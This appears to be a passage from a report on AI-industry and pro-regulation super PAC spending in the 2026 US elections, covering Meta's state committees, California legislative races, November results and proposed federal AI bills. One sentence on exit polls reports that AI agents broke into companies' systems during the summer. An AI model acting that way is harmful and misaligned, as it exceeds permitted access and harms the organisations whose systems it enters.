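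The complaint about Republicans is accurate for some candidates. Maloy has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Defending Our Values also spent roughly $250,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Ricketts has long supported export controls on AI chips. But De La Cruz, Marques and Singer had never served in Congress, so they had not voted on any federal AI bills.

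New candidates rarely have such a record, and a network that wants to pass a federal law needs supporters in both parties. Some of these candidates may have made private commitments, but voters cannot hold them to those, and the network's Texas ads, like many of Leading the Future's, did not mention AI.

### Guardrails Alliance and other newer groups

Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two progressive organisers, launched the super PAC Guardrails Alliance on June 18, 2026, five days before the New York primary. It takes money from technology workers, unions and parents. Constantin (*Guardrails Alliance*, 2026) reported that the group had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. The group's filing showed nearly $400,000 in cash on June 30, so much of the $5 million had probably been pledged but not yet received.

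Seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000. Fearn (2026) notes that they include researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, so some of OpenAI's safety staff were paying to oppose a network that the company's president funds. These donors are still tied to the industry because they work for a frontier developer, but none of them can speak for OpenAI or decide what it lobbies for.

Guardrails Alliance is more openly political than Public First. Thomas said people could still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector", according to Blavity. Carson and Stewart would find it hard to say that and keep supporting Republicans. Guardrails Alliance also campaigns for workers' rights, which are not among Public First's four priorities.

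Public First and Guardrails Alliance also use different tactics. Only about 4 per cent of Public First's independent expenditures paid for attacks. In October, Guardrails Alliance targeted industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). On the same day, Guardrails Action, apparently a sister group, warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

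This is deterrence, which critics also accuse Leading the Future of using. Guardrails Alliance has much less money to back up its threats. Even if it had collected the full $5 million, it would have had less than Think Big spent against Bores alone. It is relying on politicians already being nervous about voters who dislike AI companies.

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation of AI and data centres (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). That included $2.5 million in late ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). The group's leaders think Democrats now have an advantage over Republicans on AI regulation. Campaigning on the issue might win elections, but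 it could make a bipartisan bill harder to pass, because Republicans would have less reason to support something that helps their opponents.

On the right, a coalition of parents, technologists and conservative groups launched the Alliance for a Better Future in March 2026. Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, and the group planned to spend at least $10 million that year on advertising and advocacy, according to its launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). The coalition grew out of campaigns for children's online safety and talks much more about chatbots than about catastrophic risk. Its supporters might therefore be satisfied with a child safety law that did nothing about frontier models, like the package the White House was offering in exchange for preemption.

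### Campaigns that do not depend on large donors

Some groups try to make the industry's money embarrassing to accept instead of matching it. In April 2026 a group of advocacy organisations wrote to Democrats backed by Leading the Future, urging them to reject its help. Action Network's petition *No AI money in politics* asks politicians to refuse the super PAC's funding and publicly condemn its aims. The petition overstates its case by describing the super PAC network as a $200 million project of OpenAI, Palantir and venture capitalists.

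A candidate cannot really refuse this money, because a super PAC buys its own ads. The candidate can at most disown the support publicly, as Representative Val Hoyle briefly did. Petitions and letters cost very little and are at least a way to tell voters who paid for an ad that never mentions AI.

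## Spending on state legislatures: Meta's committees and the California races

While super PACs spent on congressional races, technology companies and investors also funded campaigns for the state legislatures that write AI safety laws. Meta put $65 million into committees for state races, then took $25 million back before the November elections. In California, the industry and its investors spent at least $50 million, and at least nine of the Democrats they backed won seats. Some of this spending was openly about AI. Much of the rest came from donors who say they mainly want to counter the power of unions, but it may still affect AI law.

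### Why a state seat is a cheaper target

A member of the California Assembly has one vote in 80 and a state senator one in 40, compared with one in 435 in the US House. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* notes that bills also pass much more easily in statehouses than in Washington. California's Democrats have a supermajority, so they can pass an AI bill without Republican votes. The legislature considered more than 50 AI bills in the session that began in December 2024, according to CalMatters' *Big tech spends big in California*. A company that wants to shape those bills can therefore concentrate its spending on a few races between Democrats.

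Campaigns for the legislature usually cost less too, although California's are still expensive. California Political Review's *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) put the most expensive contest of the autumn at $5.6 million by mid-October, including spending by both candidates and outside groups. Outside groups alone spent about $41 million on the New York primary that Alex Bores lost.

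Even large sums can fail in a statewide race. Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, spent nearly $250 million on his own campaign for governor and was a distant third the day after the June primary, according to CalMatters' *Five things to know about California's election* (2026). San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, was backed by some of the best-known people in Silicon Valley and more than $34 million in direct and outside money, but won less than 4 per cent of the vote. Firstenberg (2026), in *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, a critical report on tech donors, observes that $1 million has little effect in a campaign for governor but makes a real difference in a local one.

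California's contribution limits add to outside groups' advantage. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) explain in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that one person can give a legislative candidate only $5,900 per election, while independent expenditures have no limit. A candidate facing $9 million of hostile advertising would need more than 1,500 donors at the legal maximum to match it. Companies with federal contracts can also fund a state committee in their own name, since the federal contractor ban does not apply.

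### Meta's four committees

| Committee | Where it works | Money from Meta | Refunded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Any state, both parties | $45 million | $22 million in July and August |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California, both parties | $20 million | $3 million in August |
| Forge the Future Project | Texas, Republicans | $1.4 million in February 2026 | – |
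| Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois, Democrats | – | – |

The first two gifts add up to the whole $65 million. Meta must therefore have paid for the other two committees through the American Technology Excellence Project or with additional money. (Freeman (2026), in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, gives the two amounts, but only the $20 million went to a committee limited to California.)

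Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025 to fight state technology bills that it considered badly drafted. Brian Baker, a veteran Republican operative, runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. According to Axios, Meta gave the committee three aims: defending American technology companies, advocating AI progress, and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Meta faces state bills on children's safety as well as on frontier models, so only part of the committee's money was aimed at AI safety laws.

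Meta's California committee is led by Brian Rice, the company's vice president of public policy. By the end of 2025 it had spent just over $329,000 of its $20 million, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers, and had $19.7 million left.

In the summer of 2026, Meta got back almost half of what it had given the American Technology Excellence Project. A spokesperson described the refunds as "adjustments" and would not explain them, according to The Daily Beast, citing the New York Times. One possible reason is that by July the money could influence far fewer races, since most state legislative seats are safe for one party and are decided in the primaries. Meta may also have decided that its support was starting to hurt candidates. The widely quoted figure of $65 million overstates the size of Meta's campaign, since the two main committees kept at most $40 million.

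It is also unclear where all of the California money went. The committee spent $2.6 million on legislative races and about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. After those expenses and the refund, roughly $13 million remains. Some of it may have gone to California Leads, another committee that Meta funds, and some may be unspent. The spending on Becerra made sense for a company interested in AI law, because Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had shown that a governor can block a bill that most legislators support.

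### Meta's spending in the Texas primaries

Forge the Future Project spent more than $1.2 million on 12 Republicans before the Texas primary in March 2026. Waltens, of the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, listed the amounts from the committee's filings.

| Candidate | Office | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | About $495,000 |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate | About $194,000 |
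| David Cook | State Senate | About $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | About $152,000 |
| Eight sitting members | State House | Just under $9,000 to nearly $38,000 each |

In Texas, $38,000 was enough to make a House member one of Meta's larger beneficiaries in that chamber. Incumbents usually win their primaries, so these small sums probably did more to create goodwill than to decide who held the seats. That goodwill could be useful soon, because Texas legislators expect to take up AI and data centres again in their next session.

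The biggest payment is harder to connect to AI safety because the comptroller manages the state's finances and does not vote on bills. But the office certifies large data centres for a sales tax exemption, which matters to a company building them. Meta has not said publicly what it wants from the Texas legislature, beyond support for innovation and AI-related economic development.

### The groups behind the California spending

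Two new committees accounted for most of the $50 million spent in California, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Meta's own committee spent much less.

| Committee | Main funders | Spending on legislative races | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow California | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and Tim Draper, a venture capitalist | $24 million | A "counterforce" to union spending |
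| California Leads | Meta and Google | $17 million | "Real-world solutions rather than ideological fights" |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Meta | $2.6 million | Candidates open to "AI innovation" |

The three committees account for $43.6 million of the total. The other $6 million or so presumably came from companies such as Airbnb and Uber, which also paid for outside campaigns.

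Estimates of the industry's share of all outside spending vary. Johnson and Kimelman found on October 30 that technology interests had given at least 20 per cent of contributions to outside groups active in legislative races. Wolffe's later figures suggest a larger share. Grow California and California Leads alone accounted for 30 per cent of independent expenditures, which implies a total of about $137 million, and $50 million would be more than a third of that. The 20 per cent figure is a minimum and covers contributions to the groups, while the later figures cover their spending.

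Outside spending on the legislature had reached a record of more than $128 million by October 29, compared with nearly $100 million in 2024 and $74.2 million in 2022. Technology money wholly or partly funded five of the ten biggest spenders.

Google also helped fund Legislative Action PAC, which Republican strategists set up to hold seats the party had gained in 2024. The group and its offshoots spent at least $6 million on Republicans between April and October. Google was therefore helping moderate Democrats against progressives in some districts and Republicans against Democrats in others.

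Anthropic gave $900,000 to California Democrats, including $45,000 to the party's San Francisco organisation, which was spending heavily on competitive state Senate contests outside the city, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The $45,000 is less than a fiftieth of what Meta's committee spent on legislative candidates, and there is no sign that Anthropic chose which candidates the money helped.

Other industries used this approach before AI companies did. In 2024, outside groups spent more than $20 million on four Los Angeles-area races between Democrats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *These special interests are spending big* (2024). Oil companies, unions, police groups and large technology companies took part. One oil-backed committee had raised more than $11 million and spent about $700,000 supporting one state Senate candidate. In 2026, Grow California contributed more than six times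 that $700,000 to one Senate race.

### Assembly District 67

In April 2026 Ada Briceño, a labour leader and former hotel worker, expected to do well in the primary for Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. The California Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed her. Her campaign's polling showed her well ahead of the next Democrat, Mark Pulido, a member of the Cerritos city council.

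Between April 9 and the primary on June 2, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen supplied most of it. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. Two local cardrooms (gambling businesses) spent $500,000 on Briceño's side. Pulido advanced to the November election and won the seat.

California's primary rules made the money especially valuable. Candidates of all parties appear on one ballot, and the top two advance to November. In a district that leans Democratic, a Republican often takes one of those places because several Democrats split their party's vote. The leading Democrat can then expect an easy win in November. In such a race, a group that wants a moderate Democrat only has to help him beat his strongest Democratic rival in a low-turnout primary, and doesn't have to do so again before the larger November electorate.

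If two Democrats advance instead, the contest continues for another five months, as it did in Assembly District 68. Jessie Lopez advanced from the primary despite more than $1.1 million of attack ads from Grow California, and faced David Penaloza again in November. By mid-October, Grow California and California Leads had spent another $2.7 million supporting Penaloza, while unions had spent $1.4 million on Lopez's side.

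Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido had "absolutely" advanced because of the money. She is not a neutral judge, and a campaign's private polls in April are an unreliable baseline. But her explanation is more convincing than the claim that Bores lost because of Think Big's spending. Groups supporting Bores outspent his attackers by more than two to one, whereas outside money in District 67 favoured Pulido by about eighteen to one. Briceño also had far less national press coverage than Bores did to offset her disadvantage in outside spending.

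The spending against Briceño slightly exceeded the $8.16 million Think Big spent against Bores, so Assembly races can be expensive too. But four large donors shared the cost in District 67, and their reasons for spending differed. Airbnb's business, for example, depends on short-term rental rules, which have nothing to do with AI.

Voters would have learned little about these reasons from the ads. Firstenberg found that Grow California's ads for Pulido relied on working-class people and his ties to the area, and avoided technology and AI. The two candidates probably differed on AI, since Briceño had called for regulating it, but the side that spent the most had no interest in raising the issue.

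### Other victories, and why the success rate misleads

The imbalance was just as large in Senate District 26 in Los Angeles County. Outside groups spent $9 million for Sara Hernandez, an attorney, including $4.6 million from Grow California. Nurses and environmental groups spent $450,000 for her more progressive opponent, Sarah Rascón. Hernandez won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree*, which reprints Wolffe's story.

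Hernandez said in a video that her campaign took no money from crypto, AI or large technology companies, and asked people not to "rope me in with outside money". She gave up very little by refusing the industry's contributions, because a committee funded by technology investors was spending millions on her behalf.

Rascón's main complaint was not about AI either. She wanted to succeed María Elena Durazo, a progressive senator whose bill raised fines for unsafe non-residential buildings after a warehouse fire sickened hundreds of people. Legislators elected with technology money will also vote on warehouses, rents and wages, and donors who care about those subjects may benefit more from the spending than frontier developers do.

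The two new committees backed 12 candidates, 11 of whom got through the June primary, by Firstenberg's count. CPA Practice Advisor's *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* reports that candidates backed by Grow California advanced in eight contests. Almost all the favoured candidates then won in November.

The money had less influence than this record suggests, because the groups used detailed polling and chose local politicians whom many voters already knew. Political analysts told KQED that the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. Some of those candidates would have won anyway. But where two Democrats were competing, the money could still help decide which one won.

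### Races the money lost

Grow California's clearest defeat came in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. It spent nearly $4 million supporting Marin County supervisor Eric Lucan against Jackie Elward, a union-backed member of the Rohnert Park city council. Elward won, as KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reported.

David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, thought the spending had backfired. Grow California and groups representing real estate and insurance agents had all advertised early, without coordinating, and made Elward better known. Voters who disliked the technology industry's money then held it against Lucan, even though he had disowned it. Elward used the issue throughout her campaign, much as Bores had.

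It is unclear why this worked for Elward when similar attacks on outside money failed elsewhere. Briceño had less than two months between the start of the spending and the primary, whereas Elward reached November and had time to make the donors a campaign issue. Her district may also have been more receptive. TechEquity Action, the political arm of a Bay Area nonprofit, also drew attention to the money with a $1 million advertising campaign that directed voters to a website on who was paying. It was competing with at least 50 times as much spending.

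Several Republicans backed by California Leads lost. State Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis lost their seats, and Ed Musgrove lost a state Senate race in San Diego. The group had spent $1.1 million supporting Wallis by mid-October, and his own campaign had outspent his Democratic opponent's by six to one. But the Democratic Party gave her about $1.8 million from mid-September, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans nationally. Spending seems to have been more effective in races between Democrats than at protecting Republicans from a national swing.

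### How much of this was about AI

Meta's California committee says it wants legislators who are receptive to AI innovation. It spent most of its $2.6 million on Scott Sakakihara, a former Palantir executive who won a seat in the state Senate. Two other candidates it supported, Andrae Gonzales and Annalisa Perea, won seats in the Assembly.

Grow California and California Leads deny campaigning on any particular issue. Shaudi Fulp, a strategist for Grow California, says the group wants legislators who are not "a rubber stamp for any special interest", including the technology industry. Larsen has long complained about the influence of unions in Sacramento. He and his wife spent $25 million during the election cycle, and he gave $7.5 million to groups opposing a proposed tax on billionaires. His views on unions and taxes therefore explain his choices without reference to AI.

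He has also supported AI regulation. In October he told KQED that California should "stop all new building" of data centres until it had more AI regulation, and he had paid for $3.3 million of ads supporting Bores in New York. Yet Grow California spent millions against Elward, who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI". It also attacked Briceño and Lopez, labour organisers who had called for AI regulation.

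Larsen may want stricter rules and still be making them less likely. In California, candidates with strong union support often also favour regulating technology companies. A donor who helps defeat them to reduce union influence also removes votes for AI bills, whatever he thinks of those bills. The donors' stated aims are therefore a poor guide to the effect of their money.

California Leads' denial is harder to accept. Meta and Google opposed SB 1047 and declined to publicly support SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and both have much at stake in current bills on AI and data centres. The group doesn't need to ask candidates for a promise on AI if it can find moderates who are generally reluctant to burden business. Its strategist, Nathan Click, declined to be interviewed about the results.

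The industry responds to critics that technology companies are defending their interests like anyone else. Unions also spend heavily on the legislature, and voters in District 68 heard from both sides. Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, accepts that the donors do not all want the same thing but objects to the scale of their spending. In District 67 and Senate District 26, nobody on the other side came close to matching it, which supports her objection.

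### How the new legislators may vote

Eight of the nine winners have never served in the legislature, so they have no voting records there. Wolffe told the public radio station KALW that a few of them have promised to put guardrails on AI and act as a check on the industry. But she thought their backgrounds and allies made them more sympathetic to data centres and lighter regulation (*Tech money proves effective in state elections*).

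Nine of 120 legislators cannot block a popular bill by themselves while Democrats hold a supermajority. They could have more influence in committees, where a few moderate Democrats can insist on amendments. SB 53, for example, lost its audit requirement through amendments before the final vote. A new member could help weaken an AI safety bill in committee, then vote for it and tell voters so.

SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, is also leaving the legislature for Congress. Another member would have to take on the companies to bring back something like the audit requirement, knowing what happened to Briceño.

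Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, expects the money to be a big influence on the new members, but not the only one, because they also have to serve their districts. "One billionaire isn't the same as 100,000 votes," he said. Data centres may soon test whether votes outweigh the money, since many residents dislike having them nearby. A bill on incident reports or model audits is much less likely to produce angry local meetings. The Assembly members will face voters again in 2028, and Click has already said that California Leads is not taking its "foot off the gas" for that election.

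## The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and both AI networks claimed success. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, according to NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still too close to call in that tally, including Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and Public First more than $63 million by its own count.

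Most of those winners ran in safe seats and would probably have won without help. Leading the Future's candidates mostly lost in close races, though the networks spent little on them. Republicans also lost almost everywhere that year, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to any one result.

### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won at least 85 per cent of the time, and Public First's won 59 per cent. These rates don't measure whether the spending changed any results, because a group that backed 41 certain winners and lost all seven of its close races would have the same record as Leading the Future.

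Donors like to back candidates who are already ahead. Christopher Lee, who used to work for the House Democrats' campaign committee, told Fortune (2026) that money is "an indicator of viability, not a cause of it". An industry group also has reason to prefer safe seats, because the people who win them will probably vote on AI bills for years and may remember who helped them.

The crypto network Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million the network spent backed losing candidates.

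The table covers general-election races involving the AI networks that reporters treated as competitive.

| Race | Candidate | Network | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million, including Building the Future | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | About $590,000, after $877,000 in the primary | Lost |
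| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | Over $500,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | Over $300,000, in the primaries | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 by October 22 | Lost |

Leading the Future's win rate falls from 85 per cent to 25 per cent on this list. Adding Hyde-Smith would make it 20 or 40 per cent, depending on her result. The sample is very small and the list may omit a close race or two, but the gap between the two rates is wide.

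Public First backed candidates in too few of these races to give a meaningful win rate. It supported Manny Rutinel, who won Colorado's closely divided 8th district, and Singer, who lost. By July, Alex Bores was the network's only candidate to have lost, so most of its seven defeats came later. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

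White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent about $64 million of the $74.7 million in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI groups.

### How little money went to close races

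*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept article using FEC records and independent race ratings, found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

HR NEWS (2026) also reports The Intercept's figures that, by October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31 per cent of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. That 31 per cent is about $2.3 million, almost exactly what the Republican arm, American Mission, spent on Graham. The Intercept therefore probably left out another $2.5 million spent on her by Building the Future, the pro-data-centre super PAC. Including that money would raise the contested share to about 9 per cent.

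Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. Fear of a backlash would explain why it held on to that money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

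However, the network had favoured primaries from the start because advertising has more effect there. It also wants allies in both parties, and spending heavily on the races that decide control of Congress would antagonise one of them. For both reasons, it would have stayed out of most close races even if data centres had been popular.

### South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina

Darline Graham entered the Senate in July 2026, taking the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. In an August debate she said "We need to build data centers", according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and a group supporting Democrats ran an ad claiming that data centres were funding her campaign. Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that President Trump had won by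 18 points.

Reports of the industry's spending on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. The highest figure is the best supported because it equals the combined spending of American Mission ($2.3 million) and Building the Future ($2.5 million). Financial Express reported $4.5 million shortly before the election, probably from an earlier running total. NDTV Profit reported "more than $4.1 million" after the vote, but it may also have relied on older filings.

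Graham lost despite the money, but the money probably wasn't why her race was close. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Republicans were already worried about the seat when Building the Future entered the race in its final weeks. The spending gave Andrews's side proof for an attack it was already making. Leading the Future's primary ads had rarely exposed a candidate to that risk, since few viewers knew who was paying for them.

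Fox News described Aaron Flint's Montana district as reliably Republican in the spring, and he won his primary by 30 points. His primary opponent, Al Olszewski, said he "got crushed" by $877,000 of ads from American Mission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The margin suggests that Flint would have won without the ads. In the general election, American Mission spent another $590,000 supporting him, while the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

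Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina after American Mission spent more than $500,000 supporting her. That is a small sum for a contested House seat, so her defeat is weak evidence about whether AI industry spending can sway elections.

### Brown's return and Donalds's change of position

In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit for ending the Senate career of Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat. Crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him from returning in 2026, about 60 per cent more than Fairshake had spent against him two years earlier. Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, in a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centres, as Miller and colleagues reported.

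The two races are a rough test of Fairshake's claim. The candidate and the state were the same, and the industry spent more, but the result changed with the national mood. Brown's win also weakens the warning that Leading the Future had tried to copy. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them. Some of that fear will surely remain, because Brown was a former senator in one of the most closely watched races in the country, and a new House member could not count on raising enough money to survive a similar attack.

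Byron Donalds's election as governor of Florida disappointed the AI industry. Leading the Future ran ads for him, but he supported state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose. As governor, he will be able to sign or veto such laws, and he has little reason to want Congress to take that power away.

Other winners stayed closer to the network's position. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, had received nearly $600,000 in support from the network's Democratic arm. He said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal law, a view he may have held regardless of that support.

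### What the exit polls asked

Fifty-six per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Crowell & Moring says the question was about the vote for Congress, and Lau and colleagues attribute the finding to NBC's exit poll. In the same poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help.

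The 56 per cent figure does not show how many voters had frontier models in mind, because the question asked about AI and data centres together. It may also be inflated, because people tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name. In the Blue Rose Research survey earlier in the year, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues. Concern grew over the summer, as AI agents broke into companies' systems and more towns fought data centres, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference between the two results.

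Voters also say they dislike the industry's election spending. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said support from AI super PACs would make them less likely to back a candidate, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). But this can affect their votes only if they know about the support. South Carolinians heard about it from opposing ads, but few voters elsewhere would have.

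### Data centre votes and frontier safety

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day, Stan reported. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, perhaps because it includes later results or counts differently. Majorities were well over 60 per cent and as high as 80 per cent, according to *From Sea To Shining Sea, America Smacked Down The Billionaire Oligarchs*, a partisan commentary in The National Memo.

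These votes are the clearest measure of public opinion on any part of the AI industry, because people voted on the issue itself instead of on a candidate. But a ban on new data centres would not require developers to report safety incidents or submit to audits. HR NEWS argues that the opposition has more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears about AI. Worries about jobs are also separate from safety, since a company could follow every rule in SB 53 while its models replaced thousands of workers.

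Evidence of support for safety rules themselves comes mostly from opinion polls. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The question is better than most because it includes this trade-off. But it also covers data security, which many people support for privacy reasons, and it doesn't specify whether states or Congress should write the rules.

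Congress has also treated the issues differently. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect households from some of the costs of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. No frontier safety bill had by then come to a vote in either chamber. A member can therefore respond to voters' anger about electricity prices and still vote to override California's safety law, and few of those voters would see a contradiction.

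Some candidates connected the two subjects. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won Michigan's 7th district, made opposition to a local data centre a main part of his campaign and also called for a pause in AI development. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

Leading the Future's allies also linked AI policy to data centres, somewhat to their own disadvantage. On August 31 its nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with about $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The nonprofit was also launching Building the Future, which would support state as well as federal candidates, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*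 (2026). Few voters understood the network's proposal for a single federal AI law, and the network could have argued for it without defending data centres, which many voters disliked.

### How much the national swing explains

The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Democrats gained seats in places where AI was not a leading issue. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no special interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races.

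The AI networks' results fit this explanation well. Republicans backed by either network tended to lose close races, regardless of their views on regulation, while Moskowitz won with Leading the Future's support. If siding with the industry had been enough to make a candidate lose, he should have been at risk too, although his voters may not have known about the money.

The swing between the parties cannot explain every result. Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres. The group had also spent $300,000 supporting her, UA.News reported. One race with other issues at stake isn't much evidence. The data centre measures are more convincing, since majorities of 60 to 80 per cent in so many places must have included many Republicans.

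AI may also have contributed to the swing. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on data centres and won. A Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China on AI had put voters off. But Democrats won in so many places that some who campaigned on data centres would have won even if the issue had changed no votes. A better test would compare those candidates with Democrats in similar districts who ignored AI.

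### Compared with Musk and the crypto industry

The AI networks were among the largest single-issue spenders, but several other donors and groups spent far more. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit and The Straits Times.

| Spender | Amount | Largest bet |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund | Over $558 million | Five Senate races, all lost |
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Texas, at least $205 million; lost |
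| Fairshake | $166 million | Ohio Senate race; lost |
| Public First | Over $63 million | Alex Bores, $15 million; lost |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Against Bores, $8 million; won |

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by White that Stan cites. Campaigns and groups raised more than $16 billion for the elections, Arab48 reported, so the AI spending equaled about 0.5% of the money raised. It stood out only where it was concentrated, as in New York.

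The totals for AI groups leave out much of what people in the industry gave. They exclude Musk's spending in Texas, although he runs xAI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Less than half of it went to Leading the Future. A Republican senator who wanted Andreessen and Horowitz's goodwill could therefore have had reasons to listen to them on AI without receiving help from an AI super PAC.

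### What the new majorities have promised

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the House majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. When someone suggested televised trials for technology executives, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked about how much paper the coming subpoenas would need.

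Investigations are the easiest promise to keep, because a committee can call witnesses and demand documents without the president's signature. Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and the administration's chip export policy, according to Lau and colleagues. The chip inquiry may get most of the attention at first because it involves a scandal over the chief executive's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

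It is less clear who will lead the work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their authority. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to serious incidents.

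Lawmakers have announced or introduced a wide range of bills, which Crowell & Moring surveyed in November:

- The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal on safety plans and audits.
- Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.
- Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut down their systems, and the government to be able to order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.
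- Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place.
- Scott Wiener, now a representative-elect, wants independently verified safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers.

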